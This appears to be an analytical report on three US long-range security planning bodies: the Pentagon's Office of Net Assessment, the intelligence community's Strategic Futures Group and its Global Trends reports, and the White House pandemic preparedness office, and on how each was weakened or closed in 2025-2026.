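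Marshall worked for 12 secretaries of defence, one of them twice, and retired at 93. Unlike the NSC's detailees, he could study one question for longer than most officials' entire careers. An obvious weakness of the arrangement was that one man chose the questions and the contractors for more than 40 years, so it would have been hard for anyone in the Pentagon to describe the office apart from him.

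### Putting a price on the Soviet military

Marshall set out his method in an August 1972 memorandum, while he was still on the NSC staff. He wanted comparisons that went beyond counting weapons and covered how each side trained and supplied its forces, and how it designed and bought its equipment. He meant the results to be diagnostic, showing where each side was efficient or wasteful and leaving others to decide how many divisions or ships the country needed.

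A typical assessment took one part of the competition, such as the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe, and collected data on both sides over many years to see which way it was moving. The staff then looked for asymmetries, or differences in kind between the two sides. For example, one side might rely on quick reinforcement from overseas and the other on large forces already in place. They also tried to work out how the rival's planners measured the balance, because an American strength that Soviet generals did not notice would not deter them. They stated what they did not know and ended with a short account of the main problems and opportunities for the secretary.

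One of Marshall's longest-running questions was how heavily military spending, measured as a share of national product, weighed on the Soviet economy. Western analysts did not believe Moscow's published defence budget, so CIA economists made their own estimate by counting soldiers, tanks and submarines and adding up what each would cost. In the early 1970s they concluded that the Soviet Union spent about 6 to 8 per cent of its national product on its forces, roughly the same share as the United States.

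Marshall thought this estimate had to be far too low, because the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one yet supported forces that were larger in many categories. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 per cent, because its economists had concluded that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than they had assumed, so the same weapons were using up more of the country's resources.

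Marshall's office went on to question both figures used to calculate the share of the Soviet economy spent on the military. The spending figure left out some costs that did not look military, such as civilian ships and aircraft built to serve in wartime, spare factory capacity and support for allied governments. The figure for the whole economy might have been too large, because the CIA put the Soviet economy at more than half the size of the American one.

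A hypothetical example shows how much these doubts matter. If an economy produces 100 units a year and the armed forces use 12, the burden is 12 per cent. If the economy really produces only 75, the same forces take 16 per cent. Adding 5 units of hidden costs raises the burden to nearly 23 per cent, with no change in the forces themselves.

Marshall came to believe that Soviet military spending was above 20 per cent of national product. Later evidence gives more support to his view that the CIA's estimates were too low than to the size of his own figure. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev spoke of 18 per cent of national income, while the CIA's estimates for the 1980s were around 15 to 17 per cent of national product. Economists are unlikely to settle the matter, because Soviet prices did not reliably reflect costs.

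The exact percentage mattered less to a defence secretary than its implication that a rival already spending so much would have to fund any new programme by cutting something else it needed. Marshall's favourite example was the bomber. The Soviet Union had very long borders and deeply feared air attack, so it spent heavily on interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. As long as the United States kept a bomber force, Moscow would probably keep paying for defences that could not threaten American territory. In 1976 Marshall and James Roche, a member of his staff, made the general case for this kind of competition to Donald Rumsfeld, then in his first term as defence secretary. Ten years later Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, made "competitive strategies" one of his themes.

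Marshall's argument therefore reached two secretaries, and one of them adopted it publicly. Its effect on the Soviet Union is much harder to judge, because Soviet leaders had many other economic troubles and Reagan's advisers did not need Marshall to tell them that a military build-up would put pressure on Moscow.

### Judging work that few people read

The office's best-known claim to foresight concerns China. In the 1990s most people in Washington expected China to become a cooperative member of the international order as it grew richer. The office's analysts concluded that Chinese leaders wanted the means to overturn that order, and Krepinevich calls these findings "prescient". The conclusion is impressive because little of China's later military growth was visible then, and because the office had no need to find a new enemy to protect a military service's budget.

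The office also claimed some influence over how the United States would fight. In 1992 Krepinevich, then on Marshall's staff, wrote an assessment arguing that precise weapons, better sensors and computer networks together amounted to a revolution in warfare. Soviet theorists had raised the idea first, and Marshall's habit of reading what the Soviets wrote about themselves helped his staff take it seriously. When Rumsfeld returned as secretary in 2001, he relied heavily on Marshall for ways to win quickly with speed, surveillance and precision weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser story.

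That case also shows the limits of the office's advice. American forces defeated Iraq's army in about three weeks in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years. Critics said the office too often ignored the wars the Pentagon was fighting, in Iraq and Afghanistan, in favour of distant ones. In its defence, somebody had to think about China during those years, and thousands of officers were already working on Iraq. But the secretary who listened to Marshall most closely also prepared badly for the occupation of Iraq, so Marshall's access to him did not guarantee that he heard about the most urgent problem.

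The office's later work on China had a mixed reception. It promoted Air-Sea Battle, a concept in which American stealth bombers and submarines would begin a war by attacking China's long-range radars in a "blinding campaign", before a larger naval assault. Other strategists objected that bombing the mainland of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, and in 2015 the Pentagon made the idea part of a broader concept.

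Outsiders have trouble weighing these examples because most of the record is secret. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that many of the products were highly classified. Some became well known, such as the assessment of Central Europe, but others "went to only one or two consumers". This secrecy biases the office's reputation in its favour, because someone who is proud of a correct forecast eventually makes it public, while a wrong one can stay secret. Nobody outside the government can say how many papers from the 1990s warned of dangers that never arrived.

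The office's most prominent defenders, Krepinevich, Cohen and Thomas Mahnken, all worked for Marshall. Mahnken co-wrote the 2009 memorandum that urged Obama to keep Bush's planning committee. He now runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that Krepinevich once led and that received research money from the office for years. The three are better informed than most critics, and their accounts agree with public events in the cases of Rumsfeld and Weinberger, but they owe part of their careers to the office.

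The office seems to have changed what a few defense secretaries thought, but only when they wanted it to. The New York Times likewise reported that the office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director. Ashton Carter, who became secretary in 2015, wanted more attention to near-term threats. His choice of Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, to succeed Marshall reflected that wish, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*.

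### Grassley and the contracts

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa with a long record of pursuing waste at the Pentagon, spent years criticising the office, partly because he believed it no longer did its job. On 7 February 2025 he wrote to Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, to ask whether the office was still necessary and to request information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007. If the office was mostly buying studies and rarely writing full comparisons of its own, it had largely stopped doing the work it was known for.

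His other accusation concerned money. The best-known dispute was over Stefan Halper, an academic who received about $1 million from the office under several contracts between 2012 and 2016. Halper had also been an FBI informant who spoke to members of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which gave Trump's supporters a reason to care about the office's little-known research budget. An analyst in the office had complained internally about its use of contractors.

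The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the Halper contracts in 2019 and found that the office had not kept enough documentation to show that Halper had done all the work in line with the rules. A second review, in 2022, found broader faults in how the office managed its contracts, including incomplete files.

These are serious failings because the office spent so much of its budget on outside research that checking contractors' work was a large part of its job. But poor files do not show that the research was bad, which is the more damaging part of Grassley's case. The office took on speculative subjects that the rest of the Pentagon was unlikely to touch, and some of that work was bound to lead nowhere. Independent readers with clearances could have reviewed a sample of the studies and judged whether they were worth buying. Without such a review, the classification that let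 Marshall's staff write frankly also left his successor with little to show a hostile senator.

### Abolished, then restored with less

Until 2025 the office's main protection was that successive secretaries found it useful. That protection had already weakened by December 2013, when Secretary Chuck Hagel decided to put the office under the under secretary for policy as part of a cut in headquarters staff. A month later three senators introduced a bill to secure the office in law, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Office of Net Assessment within the Department of Defense* (2014). The head of the office would have reported directly to the secretary and could have sent him opinions without anyone else's approval. The secretary could not have delegated his supervision of the head. The office would also have had its own budget line, so Congress could have seen any attempt to underfund it.

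The bill died in committee (LegiScan, *US SB1906*, 2014). Congress seems to have later given the office some recognition in law, since the directive the Pentagon reissued in 2020 was written to be consistent with section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2015 (GlobalSpec, *Director of Net Assessment*, 2020). This recognition did not stop a defence secretary from closing the office by administrative order.

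*Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) reports that Grassley discussed the office with Hegseth in January 2025 and recommended closing it. Hegseth closed it on 13 March. His memo, which Breaking Defense obtained, moved the civilian staff to other "mission critical" jobs, sent the military staff back to their services, and ordered the office's contracts cancelled. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department remained committed to rigorous, forward-looking assessments, but did not explain how the new mission would differ from the old one.

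Grassley said he was "thrilled" and put the saving at more than $20 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision shortsighted. Mahnken pointed out that the United States was in a period much like the Cold War and was abolishing an office that had helped its leaders through that conflict. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by RSIS in Singapore, warned that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make miscalculation with China more likely. That effect would be difficult to detect even if it were real, because it would result from analysis that was never written. The intelligence agencies' long-range unit, the Strategic Futures Group, also closed in 2025.

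The rebuilding took longer than 30 days. On 24 October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the Office of Net Assessment but downgraded it and cut its budget. By then the old staff had spent seven months in other jobs, and the outside researchers had lost their contracts. A reopened office could recover Marshall's files more easily than the experience of people who had worked with them for years.

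The office's standing in 2026 is unclear from the Pentagon's own records. The June 2026 edition of the department's list of key officials since 1947 puts the director of net assessment among "former and disestablished positions" (Department of Defense, 2026). It gives the day of the closure as the end of Baker's term and lists no successor. The current officials listed include the heads of several small units, such as the Defense Innovation Unit and the Economic Defense Unit, but nobody responsible for net assessment. The August edition repeats the entry without mentioning a restoration (Department of Defense, 2026).

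These entries do not contradict the Post's report. The list does not cover every Pentagon office, and its chapter of former positions also includes a privacy and civil liberties post that Hegseth demoted in October 2025. Both that post and the director of net assessment had been principal staff assistants, the rank of officials who advise the secretary directly. The most likely explanation is that the restored office works at a lower level, under a head who no longer holds that rank. No public document identifies the head or the official to whom the head reports.

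In August 2026, *DoW Directives*, the index of standing orders of the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025), still listed Directive 5111.11 of April 2020, with no changes recorded. The directive sets out the mandate of the "Director of Net Assessment", a post that the department's historians list as abolished.

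## The intelligence community's Strategic Futures Group

The Strategic Futures Group's main product was *Global Trends*, a public report on the next 15 to 20 years that American intelligence analysts published about every four years from 1997 to 2021. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment looked slightly further ahead, but its papers were mostly secret and written for the secretary of defense.

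The group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts combine the views of the country's 18 intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Council answers to the Director of National Intelligence. Congress created the Director's office (ODNI) after the attacks of September 2001 because the agencies had failed to share what they knew. On an old version of its website, the National Intelligence Council called itself a "center of strategic thinking" and said its work ranged from short notes on current issues to estimates of broad world trends. *Global Trends* was at the broad end of that range.

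### How the analysts made the report

The group described its procedure in the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, which looked ahead to 2040. The analysts reviewed earlier editions for lessons, then commissioned research, gathered data and talked to people outside the government, including academics, business leaders in Asia, civil society groups in Africa and high school students in Washington. After drafting, they asked readers inside and outside the intelligence agencies for criticism. Earlier teams had also consulted outsiders. For the 2012 edition, the team held a workshop called "Pandemics and the End of Globalization" with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

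The 2021 analysis began with population, the environment, economics and technology, where existing data allow reasonable projections. Everyone who will be over 20 in 2040, for example, was already alive when the analysts were writing. The analysts then considered how these forces might affect societies, states and relations between states, which is less predictable because it depends on choices not yet made. Finally, they combined a few major uncertainties into five scenarios for 2040. They intended the scenarios to help readers check whether a policy would make sense in all five, not to predict the future.

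The schedule followed presidential elections. Analysts did much of the work under one president and published around the start of the next term, when a new administration would be writing its national security strategy. In 2021 the incoming Director, Avril Haines, reviewed the report before it went to President Biden and Congress, according to *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report* (Gale, 2021). This timing gave the report its best chance of finding readers, but it was risky because a new Director had to decide whether to put the office's name on a long public document that somebody else had commissioned.

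### Standing with the NSC, but no claim on its agenda

By law the Director advises the president and the NSC on intelligence, and the Intelligence Council's officers write much of the analysis behind that advice. According to Axios, their work can be a single page written quickly on some aspect of the war in Ukraine, or a study of a rival's nuclear forces that takes months. *Global Trends* therefore came from the staff of an official who attended NSC meetings.

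They could not, however, recommend policy in those meetings. In *Estimating the estimators*, a 2026 article on the Intelligence Council's decline, Griffin traces this rule to Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analysis. Kent thought analysts should keep policymakers well informed and, if asked, examine the alternatives "without indicating choice". An analyst who has recommended a policy has a reason to interpret later evidence in its favour, and officials who dislike the policy have a reason to distrust the analyst. Because the analysts stayed out of policy, departments that disagreed with each other were willing to consider their reports.

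The analysts also had little to put before an NSC committee, because a report on trends contains no options to choose between. If they found that several allies would have far fewer young adults by 2040, someone on the NSC staff would have to turn that finding into a question before the deputies could discuss it, such as whether to move American troops or help those allies buy more drones. The Director of National Intelligence is not a statutory member of the council, so the item also needed the support of a cabinet secretary or the national security adviser.

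*Global Trends* had less authority than National Intelligence Estimates, the Intelligence Council's best-known products, in which the agencies agree on a text or record their dissent. The 2021 team wrote that its report gave the Council's own perspective, not the official, coordinated view of the agencies. The team could therefore speculate more than an estimate allows, and no agency had to defend the report's conclusions.

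### Pandemics, China and Korea

The best-known successful forecast in the series is a page on pandemics in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008. The report's principal author, Mathew Burrows, quoted the page during the coronavirus pandemic in the Atlantic Council's *US policymakers knew a pandemic was coming*. The analysts wrote that a pandemic would probably begin in a densely populated area where people live close to animals, as in many parts of China and Southeast Asia. They expected that a slow public health response would delay the discovery that the disease spread easily, and that travellers with mild symptoms or none would carry it to other continents despite travel restrictions.

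COVID-19 followed this course closely. The analysts were less accurate about the disease. They treated bird flu as a leading candidate and mentioned the SARS coronavirus as another possibility. In their worst case tens of millions of Americans died, while the actual toll was a little over one million. They also gave no probability, so the passage is better evidence that they understood how a pandemic would unfold than that they predicted one by a certain date.

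Earlier editions show that the analysts took pandemics more seriously after SARS. According to The Dispatch's *How the Intelligence Community Predicted COVID-19*, the 1997 report did not mention pandemics and the 2000 report gave them one sentence. SARS then spread from China in 2002 and killed almost a tenth of the people it infected, and the next edition, published in 2004, contained a clear warning. Code and Dagger's *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* pointed out that pandemics were still a minor subject in that edition, which forecast the world in 2020. Later analysts continued to consider pandemics, and one scenario in the January 2017 edition included a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced world travel.

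*Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, underestimated the speed of China's economic rise. It projected that China would have the world's second-largest economy by 2025 if trends continued, but China passed Japan to take that place in 2010.

Global Trends 2025 wrongly judged that Korea was likely to be unified by 2025, if not as a single state then as some kind of confederation. It also said a unified Korea would have good reason to give up nuclear weapons, because it would need foreign money for reconstruction. North Korea instead carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017. Kim Jong Un formally abandoned the goal of unification in January 2024, and the two states were still separate at the end of 2025.

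The Korean forecast is the most useful of these for judging the method, because it gave a date and used the word "likely". It concerned the decisions of a few people in Pyongyang, which population figures and economic trends can't predict. An official who believed it would have spent more time planning for reconstruction and less on how to live with a permanent nuclear state.

### Evidence that policymakers used it

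Burrows thinks American policymakers knew about the danger of a pandemic and ignored it. As the main author of the warning, he had an interest in presenting it as the one they should have followed. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the Intelligence Council in 2008, discussed the same warning in Shorenstein APARC's *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report*. But George W. Bush knew of the danger and acted on it, announcing a national strategy for pandemic influenza in November 2005, the year after *Global Trends* carried its warning. The available accounts credit John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 epidemic that Bush read on his summer holiday, rather than *Global Trends*.

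There is good evidence that senior officials received the reports and thought them worth promoting. Haines introduced the 2021 edition at an online event held by the United States Institute of Peace. Gale, who had written about the preview of an earlier edition at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, found the 2021 release much more muted. The evidence that the reports changed anything is weaker. The Biden White House published its interim national security guidance on 3 March 2021, about a month before the public could read that year's edition, although the officials who wrote it may have seen a draft.

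Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was as well placed as anyone to put the report's findings on the NSC's agenda. When the group closed in 2025, he said that the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change without it. His remarks, as Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays them, include no example of a decision that the report had influenced. Such influence would be hard to document, because a staff member who has read the report may ask a better question in a meeting months later without remembering why.

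### The dismissals of May 2025

The group lost its most senior protector in a dispute unrelated to long-range forecasting. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Venezuela's government was directing the gang, but the Intelligence Council concluded that it was not. In April Joe Kent, chief of staff to the new Director, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote to intelligence officials that the council's paper needed "some rewriting" and more analysis so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president.

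In May Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the Intelligence Council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The International Business Times reported that Langan-Riekhof had worked in intelligence for 33 years and became head of the Strategic Futures Group in 2019, during Trump's first term. She was the lead author of the 2021 *Global Trends*. Gabbard's office later wrote, without giving details, that the former leaders had lost their jobs for leaking classified information to reporters. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without evidence the workforce could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

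### Gabbard's reasons for closing the group

Gabbard announced on 20 August 2025 that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group as part of a plan to cut her office by nearly half. She had briefed Trump and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, about the cuts two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. The Intelligence Council remained, and several other units moved into it.

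Gabbard abolished the group and cancelled the draft of the 2025 *Global Trends*. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* states that the group had neglected its purpose as the Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting arm, and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. According to the *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's team reviewed the draft and decided that it violated professional standards of analysis "in an effort to propagate a political agenda" that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

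Critics replied that Gabbard was suppressing a forecast the administration did not like. According to Straight Arrow News, former officials told The New York Times that the climate change material had become an obstacle to the president's support for fossil fuels. This fits her decision in March to leave climate change out of her annual testimony on threats to the country. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) noted that Dan Coats, Trump's first-term Director, had included it. The 2021 edition of *Global Trends* had treated the environment as one of its four basic forces, so a new edition would almost certainly have covered the climate too.

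In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former member of the Intelligence Council, argued against the closure. He wrote that few intelligence products are as detached from current political debate as the group's report, because its analysts look 15 to 20 years ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions. Readers can check this description against the seven published editions, but not against the eighth. A report can also favour one side through its choice of subjects, even if it recommends nothing, and an administration that doubts the importance of climate change might see a whole chapter on it as taking sides.

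### Judging an unpublished draft

The charge that the draft broke professional standards is the easiest one to test. The agencies' written standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe their sources, state how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Anyone with the draft could check it on each point. Gabbard's office did not say which standards it believed the draft had broken or give an example, and her own team did the review. Since the draft was written for publication, secrecy is unlikely to be a strong reason for withholding it from the congressional intelligence committees or an independent reviewer.

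Judging the charge of a political agenda also requires the text, and probably the earlier drafts and comments. If the analysts had argued for particular policies, they would have broken the group's own rule, and Gabbard would have been right to send the draft back. Griffin reports that Gregory Treverton, another former chair, wrote in 2026 that he had not known his staff's politics, apart from those of a few close colleagues. That fairly describes the culture analysts aim for, but it isn't evidence of whether this draft was political.

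Gabbard's office listed conflict with the president's priorities among the draft's failings, but this would not be a fault even if it were true. Directive 203 also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and her office promised "unbiased" intelligence in the same announcement. A forecast that supported every priority of the president who received it would be suspicious. By listing the conflict as a failing, her office made the critics' explanation more believable.

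The complaint that the group neglected its purpose can be partly judged without the draft. The series appeared on schedule through 2021, and Gabbard cancelled the next edition. Still, her office had some basis for describing the group as a forecasting unit whose main job was one report every four years. The public record contains little about what the group did for officials between editions.

None of this explains why Gabbard closed the whole group over a bad draft. Haines had reviewed the previous edition on taking office, and Gabbard could have ordered a rewrite, as Kent did with the Venezuela paper. Closing the group would make sense if she thought its staff could not be corrected, or if she did not want a long-range report at all. Her other decisions that day suggest the second reason. She told IARPA, the agencies' research arm, to invest in solving near-term problems and move away from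 long-term concepts that might never matter.

### A smaller office in 2026

The cuts to the Director's office continued after the group was gone. The office's exact size is classified, and the published figures differ. Officials told Axios that it had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, while NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* put the number at nearly 1,850 on the day of the announcement. The office had about 1,300 employees by the time Gabbard left in June 2026.

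Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, then became acting Director. By late July, the office had lost another 200 people through firings and transfers back to other agencies, leaving it at little more than half its original size, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Griffin notes that The New York Times doubted whether all the cuts Pulte announced had taken place.

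Many Republicans and some former intelligence officials thought the office had grown well beyond what Congress intended, and coordinating 18 agencies may not take 2,000 people. But these cuts fell heavily on the Intelligence Council and on the people most able to restart long-range work. About 20 of the council's people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, and the official in charge went on administrative leave.

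Jay Clayton took over as Director in August. In October, The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, which drew on a New York Times report, described how he was trying to restore the office's traditional functions. He had removed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files and stopped Pulte's plans for a private dining room. The article does not list a new forecasting unit among his changes.

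### Who does the long-range work now

Apart from the Director's new role in the government's work on AI, no public document shows that anyone in the intelligence agencies has taken over the group's job. When Gabbard closed the centres for foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, her office explained which units would absorb their work, but it named no successor for the Strategic Futures Group.

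The Intelligence Council still writes about threats, but mostly about near ones. It prepared ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which Congress requires and which covers threats "primarily during the next year". Its officers concluded in early 2026 that even a large American attack on Iran would probably not remove the regime, according to a Washington Post report that Griffin cites. The Intelligence Council can write longer-range studies without a special group, and may be writing secret ones. In December 2023 the agencies completed ODNI's *Dynamics Shaping Global Health Security In the Next Decade* (2023), a study of global health threats over the following decade, which the Director's office later declassified.

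Congress has not tried to bring the group back. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported a bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that would repeal various units, centres and councils in the Director's office.

Long-range forecasting continues outside the government. In February 2026 the Atlantic Council published *Global Foresight 2036*, which includes a survey of nearly 450 experts on the next ten years. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, publishes *Top 10 Global Risks*, an annual list written by former Intelligence Council forecasters. Outside forecasters lose less than one might expect by working without classified information, since *Global Trends* relied heavily on open research. They also write more freely. The latest Stimson list discusses worries about a "rogue America", a phrase no serving analyst could have published.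 But this freedom also makes it easy for an administration to dismiss them as opponents, and none of them works for an official who advises the NSC.

A future president could order a new *Global Trends*, but it would come late, because the analysts need many months and the report has been most useful at the start of a term. To have an edition ready when the next president takes office in January 2029, a team would have to start by 2028, while Trump is still in office.

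## The White House pandemic office created by law

*Global Trends* described a plausible pandemic in 2008, but other parts of government had to prepare for one. The health department stockpiles vaccines, the Pentagon can lend laboratories and aircraft, and diplomats can find out what is happening where an outbreak begins. Barack Obama assigned the coordination of this work to a unit inside the NSC staff, and in December 2022 Congress created by law a separate White House office alongside the council. Neither had any staff by the end of July 2025.

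### The health security directorate, 2016 to 2021

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in West Africa. In October 2014 Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the American response. Klain left after about four months, when the danger to Americans had passed. Obama's advisers wanted somebody to keep working on epidemics between emergencies, so the NSC staff set up a team called the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. Beth Cameron, a biologist, was its first senior director. The staff also wrote a 69-page playbook for the early days of an outbreak, listing the questions officials should ask and the decisions they would face at each stage.

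A week before Donald Trump's first inauguration, Obama's officials led their successors through a three-hour tabletop exercise about an imaginary pandemic. An analysis of staff turnover from the think tank Brookings found that only 8 of the 30 Trump officials who attended still worked for the president about three years later. It also found great upheaval in the White House offices most involved in pandemic response.

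Trump kept the directorate at first. Timothy Ziemer, a retired admiral who had led George W. Bush's malaria programme, ran it until May 2018. John Bolton, the new national security adviser, then merged it with the teams that handled arms control and terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. Ziemer left, and nobody of his seniority worked solely on health security after that. Bolton did not need permission from Congress, and the change attracted little attention until Covid-19 reached the United States.

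In March 2020 Cameron wrote in The Washington Post that the White House had dissolved her old office, leaving nobody there clearly in charge of the response, and had lost valuable time as a result. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the White House had not dissolved the office. He argued that the three subjects overlapped, that the experts were stronger working together, and that Obama's NSC staff had grown too large. Anthony Fauci, a prominent government infectious disease scientist, told a House committee that he would not necessarily call the change a mistake but that it would be nice if the office were still there.

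Cameron and Morrison were each defending their own work, and they agreed on more than their headlines suggested. Some biodefence experts had stayed, under a senior director whose job also covered nuclear and chemical weapons. They disagreed mainly about whether a subject is handled less well when its most senior official has other duties.

The evidence on that point is mixed. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that the NSC office responsible for pandemics had received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would spread to the United States. Within weeks its staff were raising options such as keeping Americans home from work. Trump did not ask the public to avoid gatherings until the middle of March, so the merged directorate seems to have given its warning long before he acted. Cameron's case is stronger on follow-through. The first American virus tests were faulty,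 and for most of February the United States could not track where the disease was spreading. A senior official responsible only for pandemics might have pressed the health department to fix the tests sooner, though only if that official's superiors had listened.

Formal preparations were a poor guide to results. In October 2019, 17 months after the merger, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for preparedness. Both countries then suffered heavy losses in the COVID-19 pandemic.

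Joe Biden restored the directorate when he took office in January 2021, and Cameron returned to lead it. The White House also had a Covid-19 Response Team with its own coordinator, and later a team for mpox. Congress wanted a more permanent arrangement.

### What Congress wrote into the law

The PREVENT Pandemics Act became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a much larger spending bill. It established an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. According to CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*, Congress meant to formalise the "czar" roles, such as Klain's, that earlier presidents had improvised. In the same month, Congress passed another law on catastrophic risk, which assigned duties to existing officials without creating an office.

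The president appoints the director without a Senate vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the director is paid at level II of the federal executive scale, the same as a deputy secretary of a large department. The director may hire up to 25 employees, bring in consultants, and borrow officials from other departments if the heads of those departments agree.

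The office's main function is to advise on policy for pandemics and other biological threats to national security, and to support coordination across the government. The law makes its director the president's principal adviser on the subject. Among other duties, the director must:

- set policy goals across the departments and develop ways of measuring whether they meet them;
- lead work on the National Biodefense Strategy;
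- oversee coordination on research, manufacture and purchase of vaccines and medicines, including weak points in their supply;
- oversee drills and the reviews that follow them, and see that departments act on the findings as far as feasible;
- chair a working group of departments that meets regularly;
- appoint someone to deal with affected industries within 10 days of the start of a federal response.

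Two of the office's reports come closest to long-term security analysis. Within its first year, the office must publish an outlook on biological threats that deserve attention over the next five years, and it must revise the outlook at least every five years. It must also report every two years to the president and two congressional committees on current and emerging threats, gaps in federal plans, and what the government is doing about them. Andrew Marshall's staff at the Pentagon looked 20 or 30 years ahead, so by comparison this office is mostly concerned with preparation. But its analysts and planners work together, and the law requires them to carry the outlook's findings into the president's budget proposals, a link that *Global Trends* lacked.

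The law also made the director a statutory member of the NSC, which the national security adviser is not. The director must consult the adviser, but the section has no rule for choosing between them if both want to lead the response to an outbreak that starts abroad and reaches the United States.

The health department kept its own powers. The office's director and the health secretary co-chair the body that plans purchases of emergency medicines and vaccines. The department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response remains the secretary's principal adviser on public health emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, the act covers the department's coordinating role in a separate section just before the one on the office.

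The director may give department heads "strategic direction", but the section contains no penalty for a department that ignores it. Other agencies are "authorized" to supply the information the director asks for, but they are not required to. The Senate HELP Committee's summary, *PREVENT Pandemics Act*, likewise describes an office that advises and supports coordination. The director's influence therefore depends on the president's backing, like that of a senior director on the NSC staff.

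### Eighteen months of work

Biden opened the office in the summer of 2023. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general and physician, became its first director on 7 August. He had been leading the NSC's health security directorate, which continued alongside the new office. The launch statement, reproduced in HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, called the office "a permanent office". It took over the work of the Covid-19 and mpox teams and led on domestic outbreaks.

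Congress never gave the office its own funding, although the law allowed it up to 25 employees. According to a report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station, Congress did not appropriate the money because the government had been running on temporary budgets since the office began. This can only be part of the reason, since Congress passed full-year spending laws in March 2024. Friedrichs had to rely on officials from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries.

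Accounts of the staff's size differ, from a peak of 15 in 2024 to 18 in January 2025. According to TIME, the staff spent their last months coordinating state and federal agencies as bird flu spread from poultry and cattle to farm workers. Responding to the outbreak probably left such a small office little time for the five-year outlook.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cited the pandemic office as an example of how the government prepares for sudden threats, and proposed a comparable unit to forecast dangerous AI capabilities and alert national security advisers in an emergency. Its argument for the new unit did not consider the pandemic office's borrowed staff or lack of a budget.

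### Empty, then staffed by one

During his 2024 campaign, Trump raised the possibility of abolishing the office, and some of his advisers suggested moving it into the NSC. TIME reported that more than half the staff were due to leave by his inauguration. Yet his directive on the NSC, issued on inauguration day, listed the office's director as a member, as the law required.

In February 2025 several news organisations reported that Gerald Parker would fill the post. Parker, a veterinarian, had commanded the Army's main laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases and had served in administrations of both parties. Ashish Jha, Biden's former Covid-19 coordinator, called him "a very good choice". According to Think Global Health, however, Parker was never appointed. He instead joined the NSC staff as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, working with a small team left over from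 the Biden administration. Later reports still describe him as the office's head, but Think Global Health's account is more specific. If it is correct, the White House did roughly what the advisers had proposed, without asking Congress to change the law.

Departures shrank Parker's team while the White House was cutting the rest of the NSC staff. He resigned in July 2025, and STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025) described his departure as a sign of wider disarray.

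| Date | Pandemic office | NSC biosecurity staff |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 18 staff, more than half of them leaving | directorate from the Biden years |
| February 2025 | no director | Parker and a small team |
| End of July 2025 | empty | empty |
| July 2026 | Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department | Rachel Idowu, director of bioresponse |

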